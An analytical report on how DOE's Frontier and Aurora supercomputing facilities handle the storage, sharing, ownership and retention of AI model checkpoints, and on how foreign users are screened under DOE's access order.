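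Some copies go to people who have never had an account at Argonne. Under ALCF's *Sharing Data on Eagle Using Globus Guest Collections*, a PI can share a directory on Eagle, the older twin of Flare, with anyone who has a free Globus account. Only the PI can create a guest collection, but the PI can name an access manager, who doesn't need an ALCF account, to decide who else gets in. The PI can also make a directory public, so that anyone can download from it without identifying themselves. This is useful for publishing a finished model, but the same single setting can also release an unfinished one.

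ALCF treats everything guests do in a collection as the PI's action, so the PI appears as the owner of any file a guest uploads, and a guest's deletion is treated as the PI's. Globus may keep its own records of who did what, but the file system cannot show it. Guests never apply for an ALCF account, so it is unclear whether the foreign-national approvals required for one apply to them.

It is unclear whether Aurora teams can share files this way directly from Flare. ALCF (2023) said in a talk that it allowed sharing only on Eagle, and its guide to guest collections still covers only Eagle, but the current data policy also lists Flare as storage for sharing with the wider community. A team with space on Eagle could copy its files there first. ALCF switched the feature on for all active projects on Eagle and Grand in 2024 or earlier, so Eagle projects do not have to ask for it. ALCF stressed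 that nothing becomes public until the PI chooses to share it.

OLCF users can ask for a much smaller public space, a personal web directory that holds up to 5 GB and publishes its files on the open internet. The example model is far too large for it, but the weights of a model with 2.5 billion parameters would fit.

### What happens when a project ends

When an OLCF project finishes, its members lose access to Frontier but can still log in for 30 days to retrieve data. The usual 90-day purge continues on Orion. In areas without a purge, such as the archive, OLCF keeps files for 90 days after the project ends and may then delete them. For the last 60 of those days, members can't log in unless one of them asks for a temporary extension. Administrators can read the files throughout.

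A careful team would already have put its most valuable checkpoints in the archive, Kronos. Each project gets 200 TB there, enough for 238 full checkpoints of the example model. Kronos automatically copies files from disk to tape unless they are larger than 45 TB, so there are at least two copies of every archived checkpoint. Kronos replaced an older tape system. OLCF shut that system down on 31 January 2025 and can no longer retrieve data from it. OLCF does not say what became of the tapes, so researchers who left a model there cannot be sure that nobody else could ever read it.

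ALCF gives teams longer to retrieve their files. It cuts the project's quota to zero on the end date, so nobody can add files, but members can usually read existing ones for another 180 days. They have to move anything they want to keep, because ALCF does not copy project files to tape before deleting them. If a member puts a checkpoint on tape, ALCF keeps it for two years and may then remove it. Only people with an active account can retrieve it. The weights may therefore still be on tape after the accounts of everyone who worked on them have closed, and during that time only ALCF's staff can reach them.

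These limits apply to disk and tape, but ALCF has published no schedule for finished projects' data on DAOS and warns only that it will eventually wipe the current system. A team could easily leave a checkpoint there longer than it meant to.

### Who inherits a checkpoint

Files often remain after their owner leaves a project. At ALCF, colleagues can usually already read a departed member's checkpoints, because the default permissions give the whole group read access. When the PI removes someone from a project, ALCF also removes them from the project's Unix group, so the person who made a checkpoint can lose access to it while the remaining members keep theirs.

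Under version 20.02 of OLCF's data policy, files in a member's private areas, Member Work and the member's part of the archive, still count as project data. OLCF can reassign them to another user at the PI's request, even if the member has not left. OLCF also says in the policy that it will not generally override a member's permissions to let the PI in. The two rules are compatible if a PI who only wants to look at a file must ask the member, while a PI who wants to take it over can ask OLCF. A postdoc can therefore keep a checkpoint in Member Work from colleagues but may not be able to keep it from the PI.

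Version 14.01, an older text still online in OLCF's *Computing Policy*, lacks the rule on reassigning files. It sets a 10 TB limit for Member Work, with unused files deleted after 14 days, and limits of 100 TB for Project Work and 10 TB for World Work, both with the 90-day purge. The newer policy sets all three at 50 TB and 90 days. Someone who relied on the old text would expect an abandoned checkpoint in Member Work to be gone within about two weeks, but it could remain for three months or more. The newer text is also out of date in places, since it still directs users to the tape system that closed in 2025.

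OLCF's Computing Policy gives the facility a broader right to transfer a user's data to others working on "the same or similar project" once the user's account is deleted or their association with OLCF ends. This is clearly meant to let a research group carry on after a student leaves. But OLCF does not define "similar", and two rival groups building models of the same materials could both fit the description. The policy allows these transfers without requiring them, and OLCF's promise not to open files to anyone but their owner weighs against them. A company would still want the matter settled in writing before it trained a model there. The user agreements separately cover who owns the results.

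Neither facility can delete copies that people have already taken elsewhere. But Argonne's access agreement, which the May 2026 addendum applies to ALCF users, requires people to remove "all Argonne data" from their own devices when their relationship with the laboratory ends. The agreement seems to be written for the laboratory's own business, and it is doubtful whether a university's model counts as Argonne data just because the university trained it on Aurora.

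## What do the user agreements say about ownership, secrecy and publication?

A university or company that trains a model on Frontier or Aurora normally keeps the rights to it, but under the usual agreement it cannot keep the model secret from the US government. DOE promotes common templates so that terms vary little between laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *User Agreements*. Use of the machine is free under a non-proprietary agreement, which is for research meant for publication, while a user who pays under a proprietary agreement can keep the results private. Neither Argonne's current agreement nor the older templates from Oak Ridge and Berkeley have a clause on model weights, so the status of a checkpoint depends on general clauses about data, inventions and publications.

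### Who signs what

| Who signs | Oak Ridge (Frontier) | Argonne (Aurora) |
|---|---|---|
| Home institution | User agreement with UT-Battelle | Master agreement with UChicago Argonne, except for Director's Discretionary awards |
| Principal investigator | PI agreement, in a non-profit or an industry version | No separate contract in ALCF's guide for PIs |
| Every user | Computing, data, security and user-agreement policies | Acknowledgement (except for discretionary awards), access agreement and ALCF addendum |

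At Oak Ridge, the institution's agreement is a master agreement, and the laboratory can add short appendices to it for particular facilities. The National Center for Computational Sciences' *Appendix A* (2009), which brought Oak Ridge's computing centre under the master agreement, set the cost at $0 and the term at up to five years. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* (version archived January 2021) required a signed agreement from every institution with someone on the project. A team from four universities therefore needs four agreements, each between one university and the laboratory, and none of them sets out the universities' obligations to each other.

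OLCF also requires the PI to sign a form before it processes any accounts, and this rule was still in place in August 2026, according to OLCF's *Documents & Forms*. The form has two nearly identical versions, OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), last updated in September of that year, and OLCF's *Industry Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024), updated in March. In both, the PI promises to keep the work within the approved scope, report any change to it, tell OLCF when a member leaves, and send in copies of publications. For example, a group that received time to model alloys and began fine-tuning a chat model would have to report the change. The industry version has a more detailed reporting schedule, which includes a PowerPoint slide of accomplishments.

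A team can lose access to its checkpoints if its reports are late. Under OLCF's reporting policy, version 12.10, the facility suspends a project's jobs when a report is a month late and everyone's logins when it is three months late. The 90-day purge on Orion presumably continues in the meantime.

The PI agreement is also more specific than OLCF's data policy about outside staff. The PI must identify any proprietary or sensitive information that the project will bring or generate. OLCF may then show that information to approved employees of its subcontractors to help with the project. OLCF lists the subcontractors on a web page and requires them to protect the information. The PI can object to particular subcontractors, but OLCF assumes consent if the PI raises no objection.

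At Argonne National Laboratory, individual researchers sign an *Acknowledgement* that binds them to their institution's agreement, including its intellectual property terms. They also promise to tell ALCF when they leave that institution.

### Discretionary awards at Argonne

ALCF requires the master agreement and the acknowledgement for INCITE, ALCC and its own data-science programme, but not for Director's Discretionary awards. PIs with these smaller awards do not have to submit project reports either. They must still follow the terms for using the computers, which are Argonne's access agreement of July 2024, the ALCF addendum of May 2026, and the facility's policies, including one on crediting ALCF in publications. The access agreement has no clause on who owns results or whether users must publish them, but it prohibits conducting private business or "activities for private gain" on the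 laboratory's systems. That rule is probably aimed at staff with side jobs, but a start-up testing a commercial model should ask whether it applies.

The missing agreement may matter, judging by practice at NERSC, DOE's supercomputing centre at Berkeley. According to NERSC's *Institutional User Agreements*, the user agreement allows users or their institutions to keep their intellectual property. If NERSC requires an agreement and the institution has not signed, the University of California, which runs the Berkeley laboratory, may claim first and exclusive rights. Argonne has not announced any such claim, and its discretionary users have not skipped any agreement it required. An institution that already has a master agreement with Argonne might also be able to bring a discretionary project under it, since the agreement covers later proposals that refer to it and that Argonne accepts. A company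 with no agreement should settle ownership in writing before its trial run.

### The non-proprietary agreement

The most recent full text from either laboratory is Argonne National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2024), dated 19 December. This copy is for the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility on the same site as ALCF. ALCF's version is probably very similar, because the laboratory needs a DOE contracting officer's approval to change the clauses on patents, data and publications. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2012) is an older template, but OLCF summarises the main duties in a policy that all its users accept.

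The duty to publish is stronger at Oak Ridge. Under its policy, version 12.10, each user promises to "use best efforts to publish the results" in an open scientific journal, a significant industry journal or conference proceedings. The clause sets no deadline, and a team that tries to publish but fails has presumably complied. Argonne's agreement does not require users to publish, but it does require a non-proprietary report when the project ends. Papers written jointly with laboratory staff go through the usual review. Under NERSC's *Non-Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), each side sends the other its publications for comment 14 days in advance.

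The data clauses matter most for checkpoints. Argonne's agreement defines "Technical Data" as recorded scientific or technical information in any form. It gives the user, the contractor and the government "Unlimited Rights" in that data, so each may use, copy or disclose it for any purpose and let others do the same. NERSC's agreement gives these rights only to the government. Both agreements cover data "first produced or specifically used" in the work, so the rights can extend to files the user brings in. Users bring proprietary data at their own risk, and the laboratory treats it like any other data, regardless of its markings.

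Even where the government has Unlimited Rights, the user must deliver only the data promised in the approved proposal and whatever laboratory staff need to do their work or stay safe. Unless the proposal promised the checkpoint, the government has no clear way to demand a copy from a university's own disks. If the checkpoint is on Frontier or Aurora, however, the laboratory already holds a copy. Argonne's agreement also overrides any conflicting document from either side, which could include the staff's promise in ALCF's data policy not to look at project files.

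Users must report any invention to DOE within six months of conceiving it or first making it work, and then have a year to claim title. If they do, the government keeps a free, permanent licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. It also keeps march-in rights, which let it force the owner to license the invention to others in certain circumstances. If the user does not want the patent, the government can take it. Oak Ridge's users promise to protect an invention until someone can file a patent application. This gives a team a legitimate reason to delay publishing a paper, and perhaps releasing a model, for some months.

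The government also gets a free, irrevocable licence to copy and publish any copyrightable material the user first produces in the work. The institution takes responsibility for what its researchers do. If it uses the work in a product that injures someone, it agrees to cover the laboratory's and the government's costs, as far as the law allows. A university that released a harmful model might therefore have to pay for claims against Argonne as well as itself. Users are also responsible for obtaining any export licence they need.

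If a federal grant paid for the research, the grant's patent and data terms override any inconsistent terms in Argonne's agreement. NERSC does not require an institutional agreement for non-proprietary work with federal funding. Many university teams will therefore find the rules for their model weights in a grant from DOE or another agency.

### Patent waivers and INCITE

Users can keep title to their inventions partly because DOE has given up some of its own patent rights in advance through class waivers, each of which covers a whole category of users. Berkeley Lab's *Designated User Facility Agreements* (2021) lists three relevant waivers: W(C) 2008-003 for non-proprietary users, W(C)-2008-005 for proprietary users, and W(C) 06-003 for INCITE projects at NERSC. It describes the INCITE waiver only as it applies to NERSC, Berkeley's own centre, so it is unclear whether the waiver also covers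 Frontier and Aurora. INCITE teams on those machines probably rely on the general non-proprietary waiver.

Argonne's non-proprietary agreement, however, cites 2008-005, the number Berkeley gives for proprietary use. This may well be a clerical error, since the clauses leave the government the broader rights that go with free use. A company that expects to patent something should still ask which waiver applies. ALCC has its own patent waiver, and companies doing proprietary work at NERSC have to apply for it.

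These waivers cover only inventions. A new training method could be an invention, as could a drug molecule that a model proposed. Weights fit that category less naturally, so a waiver probably does little to settle who controls a checkpoint.

### The proprietary agreement

Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2010), a company that wants privacy must pay the full cost in advance and may not use federal money. Laboratory scientists can provide limited support, but collaborating on the research would need a different contract. Oak Ridge's *User Agreements* still describes the proprietary route as requiring full cost recovery.

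Oak Ridge sets up a "USER Proprietary Directory", and everything stored under it, including software, counts as the company's proprietary data. The government and the laboratory may not disclose the contents to outsiders, although they can challenge the claim that a file is proprietary. This suits AI training well, since every checkpoint that a job saves there is protected automatically. NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) instead requires the company to put a legend on the cover page of each proprietary document, which is hard to do with a file of weights.

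The company can keep its inventions, and the government gets a licence only to those that the company builds into the facility. The company must still report its inventions to DOE's patent lawyers, give the laboratory a description of the work that can be made public, and write a non-proprietary report afterwards if asked.

Under Oak Ridge's 2010 template, the government gains Unlimited Rights in anything the company leaves at the facility more than 30 days after the project ends. But OLCF's general data policy keeps files in areas without a purge for 90 days. A company that relied on the longer period could leave its weights in the archive for 60 days while the government was free to publish them.

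Under NERSC's template for companies that win ALCC time, the government pays for some or all of the private research. In return, the company and NERSC must agree on "a meaningful list" of results and data to make public. A foreign company needs an express decision from the head of DOE's computing research programme. NERSC allows proprietary work only in exceptional cases, with its director's written permission. It is unclear whether OLCF or ALCF offers ALCC winners similar terms.

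OLCF allows proprietary work on Frontier. Its *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (updated March 2024) covers any source code, object code or data that its owner considers proprietary, so a company's weights would qualify. Users must prevent other projects from reading the files and erase them with an approved overwriting tool within 30 days of no longer needing them. They should not keep sensitive files in the tape archive for long, because OLCF cannot securely delete anything there.

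Such a project still shares the machine with other users unless it reserves dedicated time, and OLCF counts the full system against the project's award while the reservation lasts. Running all of Frontier for one day uses about 237,000 node-hours, so the median INCITE award of 700,000 would last about three days.

Aurora probably has no equivalent route. Argonne's photon source accepts paying users who want to keep their results private, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Differences between non proprietary and proprietary*. But in the ALCF acknowledgement, each participant states that their access will be under a non-proprietary agreement, and the form has no alternative.

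### Is a checkpoint a result, data or software?

If a checkpoint counts as a result, Oak Ridge's users have promised to try to publish it. There is some support for counting it as one, since a team awarded a million node-hours to build a model can hardly claim that the model is incidental. Oak Ridge also describes its non-proprietary agreement as suitable for users who need no proprietary protection "for any of the output", and a checkpoint is clearly output.

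Users promise to publish their results in journals or conference proceedings, which print articles. "Results" therefore more naturally means findings, such as how accurate the model is and how the team trained it. If the word also covered checkpoints, astronomers would have to publish every huge checkpoint that a simulation saves, which would be absurd. Oak Ridge's condition rules out special protection for output but does not require release. A team can probably leave a checkpoint unpublished as long as it does not ask the laboratory to treat the file as a trade secret.

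Classifying a checkpoint as data best fits the agreements' text, because weights and optimizer values are recorded technical information and Argonne's definition applies "regardless of form". Under that reading, the user may keep the checkpoint and use it privately after delivering any data it promised. But the contractor and the government may use it too, and the user cannot stop them from passing it on.

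Weights could be considered software because they determine what a program does, and developers version and license them as they do code. But a file of weights contains no instructions and does nothing without separate code to run it. The distinction hardly matters for paying users at Oak Ridge, because the proprietary template treats software as a kind of technical data.

NERSC exempts "Third Party Software" from the government's Unlimited Rights only if the software is commercially available, licensed from someone else and unmodified. A team that only ran another company's model might be able to use this exemption, but a team that fine-tuned the model could not, because fine-tuning modifies it.

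It is safest to plan on weights counting as technical data, because Argonne's definition of that term is very broad. A lawyer could also argue that weights are software and fall outside the definition, which does not mention software. The government would then have only its copyright licence, and it is unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in numbers produced by an optimizer.

Even on that reading, the agreement leaves much about weights open. It does not settle whether the government has rights in the new version if someone trains a checkpoint from Aurora for another month on a private cluster. It also does not divide rights between a student and the university, or require anyone to test a model before publishing it.

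OLCF bans the storage of information on designing biological weapons, but it does not explain how the ban would apply to a protein model that contains no such design and could still help someone produce one. Argonne's agreement has no clause on model weights, although it dates from 2024, when large language models were already common. DOE probably updated a form it uses for every kind of facility and did not consider the question, though the omission may have been deliberate.

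### A company fine-tuning its own closed model

Oak Ridge's free, non-proprietary route lets users bring proprietary data or software as long as all the output is non-proprietary. Suppose a company uses this route to fine-tune its own unpublished 70-billion-parameter model on chemistry data. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight slightly and saves a complete new copy of the model. If that copy counts as non-proprietary output, the company has in effect given up the secrecy of the original.

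The company could instead train an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. The adapter would then be the output, and Oak Ridge's guidance seems to allow the company to keep the original weights private. An adapter would not help under Argonne's wording, because Unlimited Rights cover data "specifically used" in the work, which fits the original model well.

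Qubit and Sorbonne's award on Aurora may raise this problem, because the team plans to train its existing model, FeNNix-Bio, further on new data. If ALCF's agreement has the same wording as the photon source's, the US government and the laboratory would gain rights in both the original and the new FeNNix-Bio weights. That would matter little to Qubit if the weights are already public. DOE has no obvious reason to publish a partner's model, but any trade secret in the weights would depend on DOE choosing not to release them.

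If the company needs secrecy, it should use Oak Ridge's proprietary route, which requires it to pay in advance, keep every checkpoint in the protected directory and remove them all within 30 days of the project's end. OLCF applies the promise to publish to "all users", which would include those paying for privacy. But the proprietary agreement overrides conflicting documents, so the company should be safe in not publishing. Administrators could still see its weights, and the government could inspect them.

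### A university releasing only its final model

Suppose instead that a university team trains a model of the same size from scratch, saves a hundred checkpoints, and publishes a paper and the final weights. On Frontier, the paper alone should satisfy the promise to publish if the team credits OLCF and sends it a copy. On Aurora, the team must submit quarterly reports and a final report. Neither facility's terms clearly require the team to publish the other 99 checkpoints.

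The team may have good reason to hold back its unreleased checkpoints, since early ones may answer dangerous requests that the final model refuses. But a non-proprietary agreement doesn't let the team bind the laboratory to secrecy. NERSC's version explicitly forbids users to mark data they develop under the agreement as proprietary. If Oak Ridge's terms follow Argonne's, the government could lawfully copy an early checkpoint from Orion and give it to another agency or a rival research group.

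The team can best protect itself by deleting the checkpoints it does not need. Argonne's agreement does not require users to preserve their files, and NERSC's requires them to remove everything by the end of the project. If a grant or journal requires the team to keep the data behind its published figures, it can copy the relevant checkpoints to the university's own storage before deleting the originals. The team should also check its proposal, because if it listed all its checkpoints as deliverables, Argonne's agreement would require it to hand them over with Unlimited Rights.

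## How are foreign users screened?

Anyone who is not a US citizen needs individual approval before using Frontier or Aurora, even to log in from another country. The Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), sets these rules. The department approved it on 31 March 2026 to replace Order 142.3B, from 2021. Officials consider each applicant's birthplace, citizenship, employer and planned work. The order has no rule about copying files, so an approved user can download a checkpoint as easily as any other project member.

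### Who counts as a foreign national

DOE counts everyone without US citizenship or nationality as a foreign national, including green card holders, who may live and work in the United States permanently. It exempts dual citizens if one of their citizenships is American. How closely it examines everyone else depends on their country:

- state sponsors of terrorism, a list kept by the State Department;
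- countries of risk, which DOE's under secretary for science chooses, partly on the basis of intelligence assessments;
- other countries on DOE's Sensitive and Other Designated Countries List, called "sensitive countries" below;
- all remaining countries.

The order does not include the lists of state sponsors of terrorism and countries of risk. *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals* (Young, 2025), a notice to users of a DOE physics laboratory in Virginia, identified them as Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Syria, Belarus, Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

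A person can belong to one of these groups by birth, citizenship or employment, or by representing an organisation based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai counts as a national of a country of risk, and so does a French physicist employed by a university in Beijing. If someone has ties to several countries, the strictest rules apply. An American employed by the same university is not a foreign national, so the order does not apply to them.

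### Does logging in from abroad count?

DOE's access rules for foreign nationals cover remote use of its supercomputers. DOE defines an access request as seeking permission to enter a site or use DOE information or technologies, which "includes remote access". Its definition of technology covers the use of scientific equipment, and a supercomputer is plainly scientific equipment. ALCF's *Account Sponsorship & Retention Policy*, as of April 2025, also states that the paperwork for foreign visitors applies to computer accounts.

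Parts of the order fit remote users badly. An approval cannot outlast the applicant's lawful immigration status, which makes sense for a foreign student on a visa in Michigan but not for a researcher in Paris who never travels and has no US immigration status. DOE asks for immigration documents from foreign nationals "at DOE sites, facilities and laboratories", so it probably does not expect them from someone who only logs in.

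Foreign users need approval even if they plan to publish their results. DOE exempts requests for information that is already public, or that a team has documented it will publish and share broadly, as long as the subject isn't sensitive. But the exemption covers only access to the information, so a foreign astronomer whose simulation data will all be public still needs approval to run the simulation on Frontier.

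The order may also apply to guests who download files that a PI at ALCF shares through Globus. DOE's definition of information covers scientific information that a contractor possesses, in any format. A foreign guest should have approval before downloading a university's unpublished checkpoint from Argonne's disks if the checkpoint falls under that definition, but needs none if it is the university's own information and Argonne merely stores it. The order does not specify which case applies, and ALCF's sharing instructions have no step for PIs to ask about a guest's nationality.

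### From application to first login

For someone who needs approval, the process runs as follows:

1. The laboratory prepares an access request. It records the information or technology the person wants to use, whether the subject is sensitive, why they need it, which DOE programme benefits, and the start and end dates.
2. The applicant supplies a personal history. Researchers from most countries provide a CV that lists every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. People affiliated with a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism complete a longer questionnaire instead.
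3. Staff enter the request in the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), DOE's national database of these requests. Only US citizens can use FACTS.
4. For some applicants, DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence asks other government agencies whether they have information about the person. DOE calls this an indices check. It recommends submitting the request at least 45 days before the start date if the check has to finish first.
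5. A US citizen decides. The head of DOE's local office has the authority and can delegate it to the laboratory's director, who can reassign it to other US citizens on the staff. They cannot pass it on again. The approval must be in FACTS by the first day of access.

The questionnaire asks for the applicant's education, publications and co-authors, patents, peer review work and current funding. It also asks whether they have received money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, whether they have ever served in its military or security services, and whether immediate family members work for that government. Applicants who submit a CV or equivalent document sign a statement that it is true and complete, and false answers can bring criminal penalties.

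DOE defines sensitive subjects as unclassified topics under export controls, research that it restricts for competitive reasons, and certain information about energy infrastructure, nuclear material and weaknesses in computer systems. A sensitive subject can lead to a background check even for someone from a country that DOE otherwise treats as low risk.

The table shows the usual requirements for someone doing research under a user agreement on a subject that is not sensitive.

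| Applicant | Personal history | Indices check | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, including dual citizens | None under the order | None | No limit under the order |
| National of a country on none of the lists | CV | None | 4 years |
| National of another sensitive country | CV | Can finish after access begins | 2 years |
| National of a country of risk | Questionnaire | Before access | 2 years |
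| National of a state sponsor of terrorism | Questionnaire | Before access | 2 years |

Nationals of state sponsors of terrorism who do not have green cards also need approval from the energy secretary, the deputy secretary or an under secretary. The laboratory can approve later extensions itself.

DOE and its contractors also have duties after a user's first login. Foreign users must report a change of employer within 30 days. If the laboratory learns something relevant about a user, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke their access. If it suspends access, it has another 45 days to reach a final decision. It must record the end of a user's access in FACTS within 15 days.

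Every foreign user also has a host, an employee of DOE or its contractor who answers for the user's activities and reports anything suspicious. The host must know enough about the work to understand what the user is doing, so a host who understands model training might notice that a team supposedly modelling alloys was training something else. DOE sets no maximum number of users per host and asks only that the number be "reasonable". A host with thirty remote users is unlikely to know what each is saving.

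### What a user agreement changes

DOE has an extra review for nationals of countries of risk who want to work with technologies listed in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix. The matrix covers emerging research that DOE thinks needs protection but that classification and export controls do not already cover. DOE's main concern with this research is economic and intellectual competition. The DOE order does not reproduce the matrix, so readers cannot tell from the order alone whether the matrix includes training large AI models.

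For a request in a restricted area, the head of DOE's local office must first agree to let it proceed. The laboratory then explains in writing how the access benefits the United States, and senior officials at headquarters review that justification. Counterintelligence staff run an enhanced background check with the intelligence agencies. An under secretary or their designee makes the final decision.

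Research under a user agreement at an Office of Science user facility, such as OLCF or ALCF, is exempt from this review. The exemption removes the justification, the enhanced background check and the under secretary's decision, but all the order's other requirements still apply. For example, a Chinese doctoral student at a US university who joins a project on Aurora under the university's agreement must still complete the questionnaire, pass an indices check before logging in and get approval from a US citizen. A counterintelligence officer still advises the laboratory before it decides, and the approval lasts no more than two years.

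DOE makes a separate concession for people from other sensitive countries who come under a user agreement. They can get access before their indices checks finish, and counterintelligence officers do not have to advise on their requests beforehand. If the check takes 45 days, the user could have an account for six weeks before any agency replies. Downloading the weights of the 70-billion-parameter example model takes about 19 minutes. DOE can revoke the account if the check finds something, but that would not recover weights the user had already downloaded.

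This concession seems not to apply to sensitive subjects. For those, DOE requires indices checks to finish before access, except for applicants from non-sensitive countries at sites with no classified work. Sensitive subjects include any research area that the risk matrix restricts, so the laboratory still has to compare a user's research with the matrix, at least to state in the access request whether the subject is sensitive. If a protein model falls in a restricted area, even a Canadian user may need a background check, and their approval would last two years instead of four.

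The exemption would not cover a Chinese postdoc employed by Argonne to work on AuroraGPT, because staff do not work under a user agreement. In a restricted area, the postdoc could need an under secretary's approval, while the student in the previous example would not, even if both were training similar models on the same machine.

DOE gives no reason in the order for treating staff and users differently. One explanation may be that staff usually have wider access to a laboratory than visiting users. DOE may also assume that users will publish their research, which leaves less to protect. That assumption is reasonable for research on a new alloy, but less so for model training, which produces many checkpoints that nobody publishes.

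### Users without a user agreement

Some ALCF users appear to fall outside the exemption, because ALCF does not require the institutional agreement for Director's Discretionary awards. DOE exempts access "to conduct research under a User Agreement" but does not define the term. If the exemption is read literally, a Chinese researcher with a discretionary award and no agreement would need the enhanced review if the work fell in a restricted area. A researcher from another sensitive country in the same position would need a completed indices check before logging in.

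The smallest grants would then get the strictest screening, which DOE is unlikely to have intended. ALCF might count the terms every user accepts as a user agreement. Teams with members from countries of risk should ask ALCF whether it does before they apply, because the answer could decide whether those members need approval from the laboratory or from an under secretary in Washington.

### Form 593 at Argonne

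Argonne applies DOE's rules through a form called ANL-593. ALCF's *Request an account* requires every non-US citizen to have authorisation before using its systems, and those without a current one submit the form as part of their account request. They give their citizenship, passport number, immigration documents and a CV. The PI approves the request before ALCF's accounts team processes it.

All outside users must renew their accounts every year, and a foreign user also has a 593 with its own expiry date. According to ALCF, DOE requires it to disable any account whose 593 has expired. ALCF warns the user beforehand, and the PI must approve the renewal. If nobody acts, the account stops working on the expiry date.

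This could interrupt a training run if the person in charge of it is a foreign national and the PI misses the warning. It could also affect the checkpoints, because ALCF keeps an inactive account for at least 90 days and then deletes it, "including any files and home directories". That covers the home directory and might also cover files the person owns in the project's shared directory, although ALCF's separate rules for project data suggest that those files stay until the project ends. A team should give another member a copy of any important checkpoint before its owner's 593 runs out.

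ALCF tells PIs not to "rubber stamp" account applications and holds them responsible for confirming applicants' identities. PIs can do that well because they know their own students. They are less able to judge whether a foreign intelligence service is interested in someone, and they have a reason to keep a good programmer on the project. The PI's approval doesn't replace the one DOE requires from a US citizen, because a PI may be a foreign national. For example, a PI in Paris could approve renewals for the team from Sorbonne University and Qubit, while Argonne staff make the decision DOE requires.

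### Refused countries at Oak Ridge

Under the 2024 version of its PI agreement, OLCF denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria without an individual review, citing a section on computers in the US export regulations. OLCF's policy guide also lists Sudan, but it is probably out of date on this point, because the United States removed Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in December 2020. A Sudanese researcher who reads the guide might not apply, even though the newer agreement would not rule them out.

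OLCF is stricter here than DOE, which allows senior officials to approve nationals of state sponsors of terrorism case by case. ALCF's account instructions don't list any refused countries. It is unclear whether OLCF goes by citizenship, country of birth or residence. Under DOE's order, a Canadian born in Tehran counts as Iranian, but that might not be true under the export rule that OLCF cites. The form asks principal investigators for their citizenship and country of birth, so OLCF has the information to apply either test.

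China and Russia are not on OLCF's list. Their citizens can use Frontier if they pass the checks, and under a user agreement they do not need the enhanced review for restricted technologies.

### Have Oak Ridge and Argonne adopted the new order?

The Department of Energy (DOE) uses contracts to apply its orders to the companies that run its laboratories. It attaches contractor requirements to an order and tells its contracting officers to add them to the contracts. Until they do, the older version's requirements remain in force. For example, a laboratory whose contract still contains Order 142.3B must follow it, even though DOE has cancelled it.

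The delay before a revised DOE order takes effect at a laboratory varies. Fermilab, a DOE particle physics laboratory near Chicago, had Order 142.3C in its contract on 2 April 2026, two days after DOE approved it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *DOE Directives/List B* shows that a revised version of the earlier Order 142.3B entered Berkeley's contract on 12 September 2023, and that the laboratory had until 30 September 2024 to implement it fully.

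It is unclear whether Oak Ridge has adopted the new order. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Contract with the Department of Energy* (2023) predates the order by almost three years. At Argonne, ALCF tells users that Order 142.3 is part of the laboratory's contract but does not give the version. The University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC* announced a new five-year contract starting on 1 October 2026. DOE probably put the current order into that contract, since it requires the order's contractor provisions in any contract that involves foreign access. Users can check the list of DOE directives, which Argonne National Laboratory publishes as a separate appendix to the contract.

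Which version of the order applies may make little difference to someone applying for an account. In December 2025, more than three months before DOE approved 142.3C, Young told Jefferson Lab's users about several of the same rules. Vetting for nationals of countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism had increased from 7 days to 45, and their indices check had to be finished before they arrived. They could no longer host other foreign nationals. People from other sensitive countries who came under a user agreement could have their check completed after they got access. Oak Ridge and Argonne are also Office of Science laboratories, so they were probably following similar rules by then.

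### Should some nationalities be barred altogether?

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, except in areas open to the public. The ban also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion. The energy secretary, or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration for its own sites, can waive the ban for an individual but must certify to Congress that doing so is in the national security interest.

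The ban applies to Livermore, the site of El Capitan, but the act does not name Oak Ridge or Argonne, which run Frontier and Aurora. Eleven senators pressed for tighter limits in a January 2026 letter, and the GATE Act, a bill introduced that year, would cover all 17 national laboratories. DOE's March order limits the ban to the facilities already in the 2024 law. The version of Fermilab's contract list that includes changes from August 2026 still has that order, so DOE had apparently not replaced it with a stricter one by then.

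Supporters of a wider ban can point out that background checks find only what the agencies already know. A student with no record will pass, and a foreign government could put pressure on that student's family a year later. DOE evidently takes this possibility seriously, because its questionnaire asks about relatives who work for such governments. A ban does not depend on detecting the pressure, and it takes effect before the person can copy anything.

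DOE and scientists have objected to broader limits based on nationality. In the order, DOE describes much of its unclassified work as collaboration "with the international community". Keeping a Chinese cosmologist away from a simulation of dark energy would protect little, because the team already plans to publish most of its results. The laboratories would also lose foreign students and postdocs, who often run the calculations.

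It is hard to tell from what INCITE publishes how many people a ban would affect. None of the six foreign institutions leading projects for 2026 is in a country the ban would cover, but the project fact sheets list institutions, not nationalities. A Russian postdoc in Chicago would appear in them as part of an American team, if at all.

Few checkpoints are very valuable, and citizenship is a crude guide to who would steal those that are, which weakens the case for banning four nationalities from Frontier and Aurora. A ban would exclude a Chinese student with no ties to the government but admit a European who works for a Chinese company, unless officials decided that the European was an agent. DOE can already restrict who works on particular technologies, which is more precise. But it has lifted the enhanced review for research under user agreements, through which most outsiders get access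 to the two machines. Restoring that review for a small number of AI projects would protect more per person excluded than banning four nationalities in every field.

### Does screening protect a checkpoint?

Suppose a university team training the 70-billion-parameter model on Aurora has four members with the same file permissions. The project has a user agreement, and its subject is not sensitive:

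- an American doctoral student, whom the order does not cover;
- a postdoc from a country on none of DOE's lists, who submitted a CV and had no indices check;
- a researcher from a sensitive country, who started work while the check was still under way;
- a Chinese doctoral student, who completed the questionnaire and passed the check before getting an account.

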